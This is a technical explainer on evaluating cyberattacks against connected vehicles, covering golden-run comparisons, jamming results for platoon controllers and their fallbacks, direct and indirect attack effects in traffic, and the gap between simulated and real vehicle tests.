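A vehicle can meet every written requirement and still cause a crash. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, 2025) studied what happens behind a remotely driven vehicle that brakes to a standstill as soon as it loses its connection. They took about 186,000 starting scenes, each with one vehicle following another, from drone recordings of a straight urban road. They then simulated the braking with two models of the following driver.

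| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions when the front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes at half that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8% to 9% | 1% |
| 2.0 s | 49% to 73% | 19% to 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% to 86% | 37% to 83% |

(The ranges show the results of the two driver models.)

These rates apply only when another vehicle is following, so they are not the probability of a collision each time a connection fails. Many scenes also come from different frames of the same recorded pair of vehicles, so the scenes provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The simulated drivers could not steer around the vehicle in front. Even so, the results are a strong reason to question a rule that simply tells the vehicle to stop. Gentler braking reduces the danger from behind but lengthens the stopping distance, which makes the vehicle more likely to hit something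 ahead.

Brettin and colleagues treat this as a gap in the specification. Whether the gap matters depends on where the vehicle drives. Stopping at once may be right in a mine with little traffic but dangerous on a busy street. For a street, the scenario needs a following car, and the requirements need to include a minimum distance between that car and the vehicle. An attacked run could then meet the requirement to stop but violate the one on distance.

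The golden run can also be wrong. If the driving software is so cautious that it stops at green lights, an attack that makes it drive on will cause a large deviation but no harm. In a software-in-the-loop test, a timing error could make the vehicle brake in the golden run, and unnecessary braking in the attacked run would then look normal. If the golden run is wrong, the finding that an attacked run broke a requirement still holds, but the claim that the attack caused the violation is harder to support.

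Checking the golden run against the requirements may reveal that the run is unsafe or that a limit is unreasonable. To find missing requirements, the tester can watch the attacked runs that deviated most from the golden run while still meeting every requirement. For example, if the remotely driven vehicle stops correctly but the car behind has to swerve, the list needs another requirement.

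## Comparing controllers and following effects through traffic

Testers often want to know which of two controllers copes better with the same attacks. The controllers drive differently even without an attack, so their golden runs differ, and so do any limits taken from those runs.

### Own limits and shared limits

Suppose a gentle controller brakes at up to 1.5 m/s² in its golden run, and a brisk one at up to 3.0 m/s². The tester then runs both under the same three attacks. The tester can judge each controller by its *own limit*, the hardest braking in its golden run, or both by a *shared limit*, here 2.5 m/s².

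| | Gentle controller | Brisk controller |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking in the golden run | 1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| Hardest braking in the attacked runs | 1.4, 2.0 and 2.8 m/s² | 2.8, 2.9 and 3.2 m/s² |
| Attacked runs above the own limit | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Attacked runs above the shared limit | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The gentle controller looks worse under limits set separately for each controller, and the brisk one looks worse under the shared limit. Both results are correct, because the attacks changed the gentle controller's driving more, but the brisk controller brakes harder with or without an attack.

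Limits taken from each controller's own golden run work well for measuring how much an attack changes the driving, but they are a poor measure of safety, because a controller that brakes at 6 m/s² in ordinary traffic would get a limit of 6 m/s². A shared limit avoids this, but the tester may then blame the attack for harsh braking that was already there. In the example, the brisk controller exceeds 2.5 m/s² in its golden run too. It is best to report the counts under both kinds of limit, along with the hardest braking in each golden run.

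A limit taken from one controller's golden run does not measure whether the other controller is safe or has changed. If the limit were 1.5 m/s², based on how the gentle controller normally drives, the brisk controller would fail every attacked run and its own golden run as well.

### Four controllers under the same jamming

The jamming study by Malik and colleagues is a benchmark, a fixed series of tests for comparing systems. Its *reference model*, a general plan for such benchmarks, has three phases. In the first, campaign setup, the tester chooses the system under test, traffic, driving scenario and attacks. In the second, benchmark execution, the tester carries out the golden run and the attacked runs. In the third, data analysis, the tester sorts the runs into classes and calculates measures such as the number of collisions.

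To compare controllers, the team changed only the controller and kept the scenario, radio model and attacks the same. The P1 and Flatbed controllers keep a fixed distance to the car ahead. Ploeg and Consensus keep a fixed *time headway*, the time a car needs to cover the gap, so their gaps grow with speed. P1 depends mainly on radio messages, whereas Flatbed also measures the distance and speed of the car ahead by radar. Ploeg can fall back on ordinary adaptive cruise control if the radio fails, and Consensus uses the positions and speeds of all the cars in the platoon.

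| Outcome | P1 | Flatbed | Ploeg | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1,475 | 1,238 | 0 | 0 |
| Braking above 5 m/s², no collision | 0 | 526 | 9 | 0 |
| Benign | 1,591 | 1,530 | 2,840 | 3,551 |
| Negligible | 366 | 281 | 711 | 0 |
| Remaining runs, presumably non-effective | 143 | 0 | 15 | 24 |

Collisions and braking above 5 m/s² don't depend on any golden run, so the choice of golden run doesn't explain the large difference between the two fixed-distance controllers and the other two. Malik and colleagues call P1 the most vulnerable, which is true for collisions but, as noted earlier, not for all severe outcomes combined.

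The milder classes are harder to compare because Malik and colleagues set the limit between negligible and benign at 1.53 m/s² for all four controllers and give no separate golden-run figure for each.

The non-effective runs suggest that this matters. Ohlsson and Sharma (2024), in their Chalmers master's thesis *Improving the resilience of a CACC controller against jamming attacks*, ran the same campaign on P1. They found that the 143 non-effective runs were all 143 runs at the weakest noise level, and concluded that such noise does not noticeably impair the radio. A Flatbed platoon that receives its messages should also drive exactly as in its own golden run, but none of the Flatbed runs was non-effective.

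The Consensus results are similarly odd. Only 24 of its runs were not benign, so in at least 119 of the 143 runs with the weakest noise, some car braked harder than 1.53 m/s². One explanation is that Consensus brakes this hard without any attack, and that the golden run came from P1. Many of the 3,551 benign runs would then show no effect of jamming. Another explanation is that even weak noise destroyed a few messages across the longer gaps that Consensus keeps, though this would not explain Flatbed, which keeps a fixed distance like P1. A golden run for each controller would show which explanation is right.

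The reason for Consensus's good result is also uncertain. Malik and colleagues credit its use of onboard sensors and each car's ability to check messages against those from other cars. Cross-checking can't help when no messages arrive, and Ohlsson and Sharma found that noise at 63% of the maximum destroyed every message. Consensus's longer gaps may have prevented the collisions instead. The benchmark can't separate the two explanations because changing the controller also changed the gaps. Running P1 with Consensus's gaps would help separate them.

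Malik and colleagues list a poor choice of scenario or attack settings as one threat to validity, and they warn that another radio model or steady driving could give different results. Jamming has no effect on a P1 platoon that is cruising steadily, so a benchmark with only steady driving could have ranked the controllers quite differently.

### Fallbacks for P1

Ohlsson and Sharma tried to reduce P1's 1,475 collisions by adding fallbacks that take over when messages stop arriving. One is a modified P1 that reads the speed of the car ahead from radar and aims for a gap ten times as long. The other is ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), which also uses radar. They tested each version in all 3,575 runs and separately reported the 143 runs with the strongest noise.

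| Controller | Collisions, all runs | Hard braking only, all runs | Collisions, strongest noise | Hard braking only, strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 without a fallback | 1,475 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Modified P1 after 0.1 s | 889 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| ACC after 2 s | 936 | 240 | 2 | 44 |
| ACC after 1 s | 725 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modified P1 after 0.1 s, then ACC after 1 s | 637 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

("Hard braking only" means braking above 5 m/s² without a collision.)

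They made one golden run, with the original P1, and used it for every version. This is reasonable here because the fallbacks should stay off while messages arrive. The results support this choice, since the 143 runs with the weakest noise were non-effective for every version, which means each version drove just as P1 does without an attack. A fallback that switched on by mistake in ordinary driving would probably have shown up in these runs.

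Under the strongest noise, the ranking again reverses depending on which outcomes are counted. Switching to ACC after two seconds led to 2 collisions, compared with 18 for the modified P1. If runs with hard braking are also counted, ACC had 46 severe runs and the modified P1 had 18. Switching to ACC after one second removed both the collisions and the hard braking. With the two-second delay, an attack that lasts two seconds is almost over before the fallback starts.

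Two versions had no collisions under the strongest noise but more than 600 across all noise levels, so the strongest noise was not the hardest test. If weaker noise lets occasional messages through, a fallback that waits for a long silence may never start.

The fallback's timer probably adds to the problem. It counts from the last message from the car directly ahead, but P1 also needs messages from the leader. Under moderate noise, car 4 may still receive messages from car 3 but not from the more distant leader. The timer then keeps restarting, and car 4 goes on using the leader's old speed and acceleration. This can't happen to car 2, because the leader is the car directly ahead. In every collision with the best version, the striking car was car 3 or car 4, which fits this explanation.

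Malik's thesis describes a 2025 follow-up, written with Ohlsson, Sharma and others, that developed the fallbacks further. P1Aa increases the gap and uses radar after a complete loss of communication, and P1Ab does the same after a partial loss. P1Ab eliminated collisions at some noise levels and reduced them by up to 66% at higher ones. P1B switches to ACC as soon as it detects a lost message. It prevented collisions under both partial and complete loss, and Malik ranks it above all four controllers in the benchmark.

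### Do longer gaps help?

A longer gap gives a car more time before it hits the one ahead. Suppose a car keeps accelerating at 1.5 m/s² after losing contact, while the car ahead brakes at 1.5 m/s². They started at the same speed, so the gap closes by ½ × 3*t*² metres in *t* seconds. A gap of 5 metres lasts 1.8 seconds and a gap of 15 metres lasts 3.2. (P1 would ease off as its speed rose, so the real times would be longer.)

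Until the collision, the attacked car deviates from its golden run by the same amount with either gap. The longer gap makes it easier to avoid a collision, as the car did in the golden run, but does not by itself keep the car closer to its golden path.

With ACC, a longer headway can also make the driving itself gentler. The version that Ohlsson and Sharma used asks for an acceleration of

*u* = −(1/*T*) × [ (*v* − *v*₂) + *λ*(*Tv* − *G*) ]

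where *T* is the headway in seconds, *v* is the car's speed, *v*₂ is the speed of the car ahead, *G* is the gap and *λ* is a positive constant. When the gap is right, *G* equals *Tv*, and the car brakes at its closing speed divided by *T*. If it is closing at 0.6 m/s, that means 6 m/s² with a headway of 0.1 seconds, 3 m/s² with 0.2 seconds and 2 m/s² with 0.3 seconds. The shortest headway turns a small speed difference into emergency braking.

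The test results match the formula. Ohlsson and Sharma tried four headways under the strongest noise, using the version that switches to ACC after one second. Many runs were severe at a headway of 0.1 seconds, fewer at 0.15, and none at 0.2 or 0.3. They chose 0.2 seconds to keep the cars close together and save energy.

At 100 km/h, a headway of 0.2 seconds is a gap of 5.6 metres, compared with P1's 5 metres. The fallback's success therefore can't come mainly from a longer gap. It more likely comes from using up-to-date radar readings instead of old messages.

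Permanently longer gaps lower traffic density, which Malik and colleagues name as the main drawback of Consensus. At 100 km/h, a full lane of 4-metre cars could carry about 11,100 cars an hour with 5-metre gaps, but only about 5,300 with 15-metre gaps. Longer gaps also weaken the slipstream, and Ohlsson and Sharma cite research in which platooning reduced air resistance by up to 35%. Both drawbacks occur on every journey, so a tester can measure them in the golden runs and report them next to the collision counts.

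A fallback keeps the gap short until messages stop, so how much it disrupts normal driving depends on how often ordinary radio problems trigger it. The tester can't measure this in a golden run where every message arrives. A second attack-free run, with realistic message losses, is needed to see how often the cars brake or widen their gaps unnecessarily.

### A reference for every vehicle

The comparisons so far have treated the platoon as a whole. To follow an attack from one car to the next, the tester has to calculate each car's deviation from its own path in the golden run. With 4-metre cars and 5-metre gaps, car 4 drives 27 metres behind the leader, so comparing it with the leader's path would show a deviation of 27 metres even without an attack. Their speeds differ too, because each car reacts slightly later than the one ahead.

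A separate reference for each car also shows whether a disturbance grows. A platoon is *string stable* if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. If the largest speed changes an attack causes in cars 2, 3 and 4 are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1 m/s, the disturbance is dying out. If they are 2.0, 2.6 and 3.4 m/s, it is growing, and a longer platoon could be in more danger. In the sinusoidal scenario, the tester can see this pattern clearly only after subtracting each car's golden speed from its speed in the attacked run.

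The effect of an attack can vary considerably with the vehicle it targets. Maleki, Malik and colleagues tested three kinds of jamming on a four-car platoon (*Modeling and Evaluating the Effects of Jamming Attacks*, 2022). Malik gives the results by target for one of them, destructive interference, which weakens or cancels the genuine radio signal.

| Target | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Car 2, directly behind the leader | 7% |
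| Car 4, last in the platoon | 26% |
| All cars | 27.5% |

Malik attributes the difference to distance from the leader. In the radio model, signal power falls with the square of the distance. Car 4 is three times as far from the leader as car 2, so it receives the leader's signal at a ninth of the power, and the same interference destroys more of the leader's messages to it. If this is right, the percentages depend on both how many messages each attack destroyed and how the cars responded to losing them. Logging the lost messages for each car would help separate the two effects.

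P1 cars use messages only from the leader and the car directly ahead, and no car follows car 4. An attack on car 4 alone should therefore leave the first three cars exactly on their golden paths, and any collision must be car 4 running into car 3. If a tester finds in the logs that car 2 or car 3 deviated before the collision, the attack has reached more cars than intended.

Distance from the leader only partly explains which car collides. When barrage jamming, which drowns the signal in noise, hit all the cars, the same platoon had collisions in 48% of runs. Car 2 was the collider in 41% of those collisions, car 3 in 43% and car 4 in only 16%. Noise strong enough to destroy every message removes the advantage of being close to the leader, so how each car reacts matters more.

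The best target also depends on the kind of harm. Malik cites earlier work by Alipour-Fanid and colleagues, in which attacking the car behind the leader destabilised the platoon most. This is consistent with the lower collision rate for car 2, because a disturbance there can spread to two more cars without causing a crash.

### Direct and indirect effects

An attack has a *direct effect* on a vehicle that acts on altered data and an *indirect effect* on a vehicle that reacts to changes in another vehicle's driving. In the ComFASE delay campaign, indirect effects may explain some of the collisions involving cars the attack did not target.

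Gaber and colleagues built their framework, published in November 2026, to study both kinds of effect in ordinary traffic. It adds 76 types of attack, in nine groups, to VaN3Twin, a platform that simulates traffic and radio communication together. In each run, 150 non-attacking vehicles could change speed in response to messages, and their new movements determined what they reported next. A tester who only edits recorded messages after a simulation can't observe this feedback, because no vehicle reacts to the edits.

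One collision shows a direct effect. A stationary vehicle falsely reported a speed of 46.19 m/s. The vehicle behind it, moving at 0.57 m/s, responded by requesting 18 m/s and two seconds later hit the stationary vehicle at 6.57 m/s.

The run that combined all nine groups of attack shows an indirect effect. At 1,357.36 seconds, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Vehicle A, behind it, responded by starting to move, then accurately reported its own movement. Vehicle B received A's message at 1,358.31 seconds and also set off from rest. During this sequence, B acted only on A's unaltered messages, so a filter that removed every false message sent to B would not have stopped it from moving.

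The logs link each message to the speed command it produced, which is good evidence of how the effect spread. They don't show what B would have done without the attack, since the queue may have been about to move anyway. Gaber and colleagues made an attack-free run with the same routes, seeds and controlled vehicles, but they used it to compare total collisions and close encounters. They don't report comparing the paths of A and B with the paths the same two vehicles took in that run.

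This comparison would be simple if the traffic before the false report were the same in both runs. If B stays at rest in the golden run but sets off in the attacked one, the attack caused it to move. If B sets off at the same moment in both, A's message did not affect its movement. B received no altered data during the sequence, so any deviation that began then would be an indirect effect of the attack.

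However, more than 22 minutes of traffic with 374 designated attackers came before the false report. By then, A and B may have been on different streets in the golden run, or B may already have deviated because of an earlier attack. If the simulator can save its state, the tester can save it just before 1,357.36 seconds and continue twice, once with the false report and once with a true one. The continuation with the true report serves as a golden run for that single message. Both continuations contain the effects of all the earlier attacks, so those effects cancel out in the comparison.

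The two effects are harder to separate when B also receives altered data. Suppose B ends up 12 metres behind its golden position. The tester can repeat the attacked run while forcing A to follow its golden path. If B is now 4 metres behind, the direct effect is 4 metres and the other 8 metres resulted from A's deviation. This works best for small deviations, because A could otherwise be forced through a vehicle that has moved into its golden path. B may also respond differently to the same false data when A is somewhere else, so the split is not always exact.

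Collision totals don't distinguish direct from indirect effects. Gaber and colleagues call a collision "attack-associated" if, at impact, either vehicle was following a speed command based on an attacked message. They stress that this label does not prove causation.

| Attacks | Collisions | Change from the golden run | Attack-associated |
|---|---|---|---|
| False speed and motion | 105 | +39 | 17 |
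| False heading and rate of turn | 75 | +9 | 0 |
| Replayed or outdated messages | 61 | −5 | 0 |
| All nine groups combined | 66 | 0 | 7 |

Under false speed reports, collisions rose by 39, but only 17 were attack-associated. In at least 22 of the additional collisions, therefore, neither vehicle was following a command affected by the attack. Some of these may be indirect effects of the attack. Others may have resulted from a command that had already expired, or from vehicles meeting different traffic than in the golden run.

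Total collisions rose by 9 with false headings and fell by 5 with replayed messages, although none of the collisions in either case was attack-associated. Changes of this size are therefore weak evidence of anything more than reshuffled traffic, especially with only one seed. The rise of 39 is much easier to distinguish from reshuffling.

In the combined run, the total number of collisions stayed at 66 even though seven were attack-associated. The attacks may have caused new collisions while preventing others. To find out, the tester can list which vehicles collided in each run, and when. For each collision that appears only in the attacked run, the tester can trace each vehicle back to the moment it left its golden path and check in the message log whether altered data or another vehicle's movement came first.

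## How far a simulated difference holds for real vehicles

A simulator only approximates a real vehicle, so the golden run and the attacked run both contain errors. Subtracting one run from the other removes the errors they share and leaves the rest in the result.

### Which errors cancel

Write *r*(*s*, *a*) for what the real vehicle would do in scenario *s* under attack *a*, and *e*(*s*, *a*) for the simulator's error. Each simulated run is then

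*y*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *e*(*s*, *a*)

and the deviation from the golden run is

*D*(*s*, *a*) = [*r*(*s*, *a*) − *r*(*s*, 0)] + [*e*(*s*, *a*) − *e*(*s*, 0)]

The first bracket is the attack's real effect, and the second is the change in the simulator's error. The simulated deviation is right only if that error is the same with and without the attack.

Suppose a simulator makes every gap between the car and an obstacle 1 metre too long. If the smallest simulated gap is 12 metres in the golden run and 3.5 metres in the attacked run, the real gaps would be 11 and 2.5 metres, and the attack reduces the smallest gap by 8.5 metres either way. The error still matters if the car must stay at least 3 metres from the obstacle, because the simulated car meets this requirement and the real one would not. If the simulator instead makes every gap 10% too long, the reduction is also 10% too large,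 and only the ratio of the two gaps is correct.

Errors that depend on how the car is driving can be much worse. Suppose a tyre model is accurate in gentle braking but gives too much grip in hard braking. A car is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from an obstacle. In the golden run, it brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after 50 metres, just as the real car would. The attack delays braking by 1.5 seconds, so the car covers 30 metres before the software commands braking at 8 m/s². The simulated tyres provide enough grip for this, and the car stops 5 metres short of the obstacle. If the real tyres allow only 6 m/s², the real car needs 63 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

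A physical test of the golden run would not reveal this error, because the simulator predicts that run perfectly. Attacks tend to cause hard braking, short gaps and lost messages, so a simulator that engineers have checked only against ordinary driving may fail in the conditions the tester most needs it to predict.

### Checking the difference itself

Researchers who study human drivers in simulators similarly distinguish absolute from relative validity. According to *Beyond Basics*, a paper on such simulators, a simulator has *absolute validity* if its measurements do not differ statistically from those on the road. It has *relative validity* if a factor such as alcohol changes driving in the same way in both places, even if the raw values differ.

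*Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* shows how to test whether a difference measured in a simulator holds on the road. Drivers took a placebo, 10 mg or 20 mg of dronabinol, a cannabis-based medicine, and drove both in a simulator and on a road. The higher dose increased weaving within the lane by 2.5 cm on the road and 3.0 cm in the simulator. A test for an *interaction*, meaning a drug effect that differs between simulator and road, found none (p = 0.74).

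Such a test can easily miss a difference when the sample is small. The same drivers also had to react when a car ahead changed speed. The 10 mg dose lengthened their reaction time by 0.95 seconds on the road but only 0.12 seconds in the simulator. The interaction was not significant (p = 0.40), probably because the analysis included only about 11 drivers.

An attack test can use the same design. The tester makes golden and attacked runs both in the simulator and with a real vehicle, and measures how far the attacked run deviates from the golden run in each setting. Subtracting the real deviation from the simulated one gives an estimate of the simulator error that did not cancel in the comparison between golden and attacked runs.

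### One simulator, errors in both directions

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared real and simulated runs of a small model car on indoor tracks. The runs included no attacks, but the results show how much a simulator's error can change with the circumstances. One driving system was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the other located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

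| System and track | Real runs that failed | Simulated runs that failed | Mixed-reality runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

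(In the mixed-reality runs, the real car drove with virtual objects added to its real sensor data.)

The simulator underestimated the camera network's performance on one track and overestimated it on the other, so no single correction would have worked for both. When the team gave the depth-sensor system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. Perception had therefore caused its failures in real runs, and the simulated sensor data had been too clean to reproduce them.

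The simulated steering had errors too. Under identical commands, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres too small on left turns (where the real car's was 1.79 metres) and 0.16 metres too small on right turns. If a golden run contains a right turn and an attack makes the car swerve left, these errors will not cancel when the two runs are compared.

### Comparing several simulators

When no real vehicle is available, a tester can at least repeat the test in a second simulator. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, the same lane-keeping system drove the same 70-metre, three-bend road in three simulators. It stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

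The researchers' remedy, MultiSim, searches for roads on which a lane-keeping system fails. It simulates every candidate road in two simulators and favours roads where the car strays far from the lane centre in both, by a similar distance. The researchers tested three lane-keeping systems and counted a run as a failure if the car strayed more than 2.2 metres. They then repeated selected failures five times each in the third simulator and called a failure valid only if it recurred every time.

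On average, 70% of the selected failures from MultiSim were valid. Searches in a single simulator, where a failure had to recur in both of the other simulators to count as valid, averaged 47%. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then repeats each one's failures in the other, reached 65%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from repeating failures in a second simulator, which the researchers also advise other testers to do. The best pair of simulators depended on the system under test. BeamNG and Donkey together gave 99% valid failures for one lane-keeping system but only 26% for another.

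The researchers did not trace the causes of the disagreements. They suspect that the cars handle differently, since the car in Udacity could not steer as sharply, and that the simulators draw the road differently.

Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with a real car. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine, for example, and may share some of its errors. A failure that appears in only one simulator can also be real, because simulation can miss real failures. On one track, the depth-sensor system failed in half of its real runs and in none of the simulated ones. A tester should therefore investigate a disagreement between simulators before dismissing it.

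MultiSim compares failures, and its tests included no attacks. In an attack campaign, the tester should simulate both the golden run and the attacked run in each simulator, measure how far the attacked run deviates from the golden run, and compare the deviations between simulators. If an attack shortens the gap by 10 metres in one simulator and 4 metres in another, and both results repeat exactly, at least one simulator has an error that does not cancel between the golden and attacked runs. The tester could not make this comparison on the 70-metre road, because only Udacity provides a golden run in which the car stays in its lane.

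### Simulated and real interference with cameras

*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a simulated attack with a real one. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt rows of a camera picture, leaving coloured stripes across it. An earlier team had photographed 100 pictures under real interference at three levels of severity. Liao and colleagues added simulated stripes to the same 100 pictures, matching the number and position of the real stripes, and ran both sets through a range of object detectors.

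Each detector's loss of accuracy, compared with the unattacked pictures, grew with severity in a similar way under real and simulated interference. Statistical tests at each severity, using three measures of accuracy, found no significant difference between the real and simulated losses (p-values from 0.373 to 0.950). This is encouraging but does not prove that the losses were equal. A confidence interval for the difference would show how large it could still be.

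Because the simulated stripes copied the real ones, the comparison shows that simulated stripes confuse detectors about as much as real ones do. It does not test whether a simulation can predict how many stripes real interference would cause. The team then added stripes to 10,000 road pictures, where severe interference reduced detection accuracy by 71% on motorways and 59% on city streets. There were no versions of these pictures taken under real interference for comparison.

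The agreement also covers only one component, and a less accurate detector does not always change how a car drives. On the road, a car that misses an obstacle keeps moving, so its next picture differs from the one it would have taken if it had braked. Liao and colleagues leave tests of complete driving systems to future work.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, also distinguishes claims about perception from claims about driving. Recorded pictures can support a claim about perception, but a claim about driving also needs evidence of how commands, movement and later observations affect one another. In the survey, 107 studies measured sensors or perception and only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions.

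### The limits of the jamming models

Malik states that the simulated jamming attacks show the kind of effect real attacks have, but do not give exact thresholds for real vehicles. Nobody has yet checked the simulated barrage jamming against physical jamming, though Malik plans to.

The radio model is one reason for caution, because it assumes free space, with no obstacles or reflections. Malik considers this a reasonable first approximation for cars a few metres apart on an open motorway. But the resulting error is unlikely to cancel when the attacked run is compared with the golden run. The signal in the golden run is strong enough that a more detailed model would probably change little, while under jamming a reflection from the road could decide whether a message gets through.

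The model of destructive interference has a similar weakness. A single number sets how much of the genuine signal remains, and it can remove the signal completely. Malik calls complete cancellation an idealised worst case because real radio conditions change constantly as vehicles move.

The noise power at which collisions begin therefore depends on the simulation and may be quite different on a road. The finding that the P1 controller is most vulnerable while the platoon is accelerating has better support, because it follows from the controller reusing the last message when new ones don't arrive, whatever the cause.

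### Physical tests of a video link

Malik also describes physical jamming tests in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio reflections and keeps out other signals. The tests represent a drone that sends live video to an automated shuttle carrying logs out of a forest, to warn it of hazards its own sensors can't detect. The equipment was a video sender, a receiver, a wireless gateway and a jammer.

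The team compared two ways of sending video over WiFi. The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) sends each packet once and does not check that it arrives. Secure Reliable Transport (SRT) can resend lost packets and encrypt the video. The team tested SRT without encryption and with two encryption key lengths.

They graded the video with two measures that compare the received picture with an undistorted one, which serves the same purpose as a golden run. One was the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

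PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / *E*)

where *E* is the average squared difference between the two pictures, for brightness values from 0 to 255. A picture counted as perfect at 60 decibels or more, which means that *E* is at most 0.065. The other measure compares the structure of the pictures at several scales. Pictures that scored zero counted as lost, and those in between as degraded.

UDP withstood the jamming best overall, with better video quality and fewer permanently lost pictures. SRT delivered a greater number of perfect pictures but was more sensitive to interference, especially with encryption. A tester who counted only perfect pictures would have chosen the less robust protocol.

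These tests measured the effect of real jamming on a real link, which the platoon simulations did not. They do not validate those simulations, because the platoon uses a different radio standard and sends short messages instead of video. Malik's team also measured only the effect on the picture and did not test whether the shuttle would still detect a hazard or brake for it. The jamming strength they used applies only to their equipment setup.

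### What a test report should claim

A sound claim specifies the simulated system, the attack and the difference from the golden run. For example, a tester could write, "In this simulator, jamming that began during acceleration caused collisions that did not occur in the golden run." The platoon results do not support the claim that four seconds of jamming will make a real platoon crash.

The report should also state the range over which each model has been checked against measurements, and whether the attacked run went beyond it. In the tyre example, it could state that engineers had checked the model only up to 4 m/s², while the attacked car braked at 8 m/s². Readers would then know that the 5-metre margin is doubtful.

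A simulator needs to be judged separately for each thing it is used to test. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, found that a simulator may be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for perception or hardware timing. The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues divides a test into six parts: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, its steering and braking, and the control computer with its software. Stating which of these were real, recorded or simulated makes clear what the evidence covers.

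### What to record for a physical test

A physical test has to repeat both the golden run and the attacked run, so the configuration stored for the simulator is only a start. The tester should also record:

- the road surface, slope and weather that the simulation assumes
- each vehicle's mass, tyres, braking limits and response delays
- the starting positions and speeds, and the leading car's speed throughout the run
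- the event or place at which the attack starts, since a real car will not reach it at exactly the same time in every run
- what the attack did to the data, including when each message was sent and whether it arrived, arrived late or was lost
- the points between which each gap was measured, and how the clocks were synchronised.

Testers can use the record of lost and delayed messages to split the physical test in two. On a closed track, software in the receiving car can discard or delay the same messages to show whether the car reacts as it did in the simulator. This part needs no jammer, so it avoids the legal restrictions on jamming. A separate chamber test can show whether real jamming causes such losses and delays.

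The real golden run also needs repeats, because wind, tyre temperature and sensor noise vary. If the smallest gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and the tester makes five golden and five attacked runs on the track, the 95% confidence interval for the real deviation extends about 0.7 metres either side of the estimate. Such a test could detect the error in the tyre example but not an error of 0.2 metres.

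If the simulated attack ends in a collision, the tester can't safely repeat it with two real cars at a 5-metre gap. If the car ahead is virtual, as in the mixed-reality runs, the real car can brake too late without hitting anything. The golden run needs the same virtual car, so that the attack is the only difference between the two runs.
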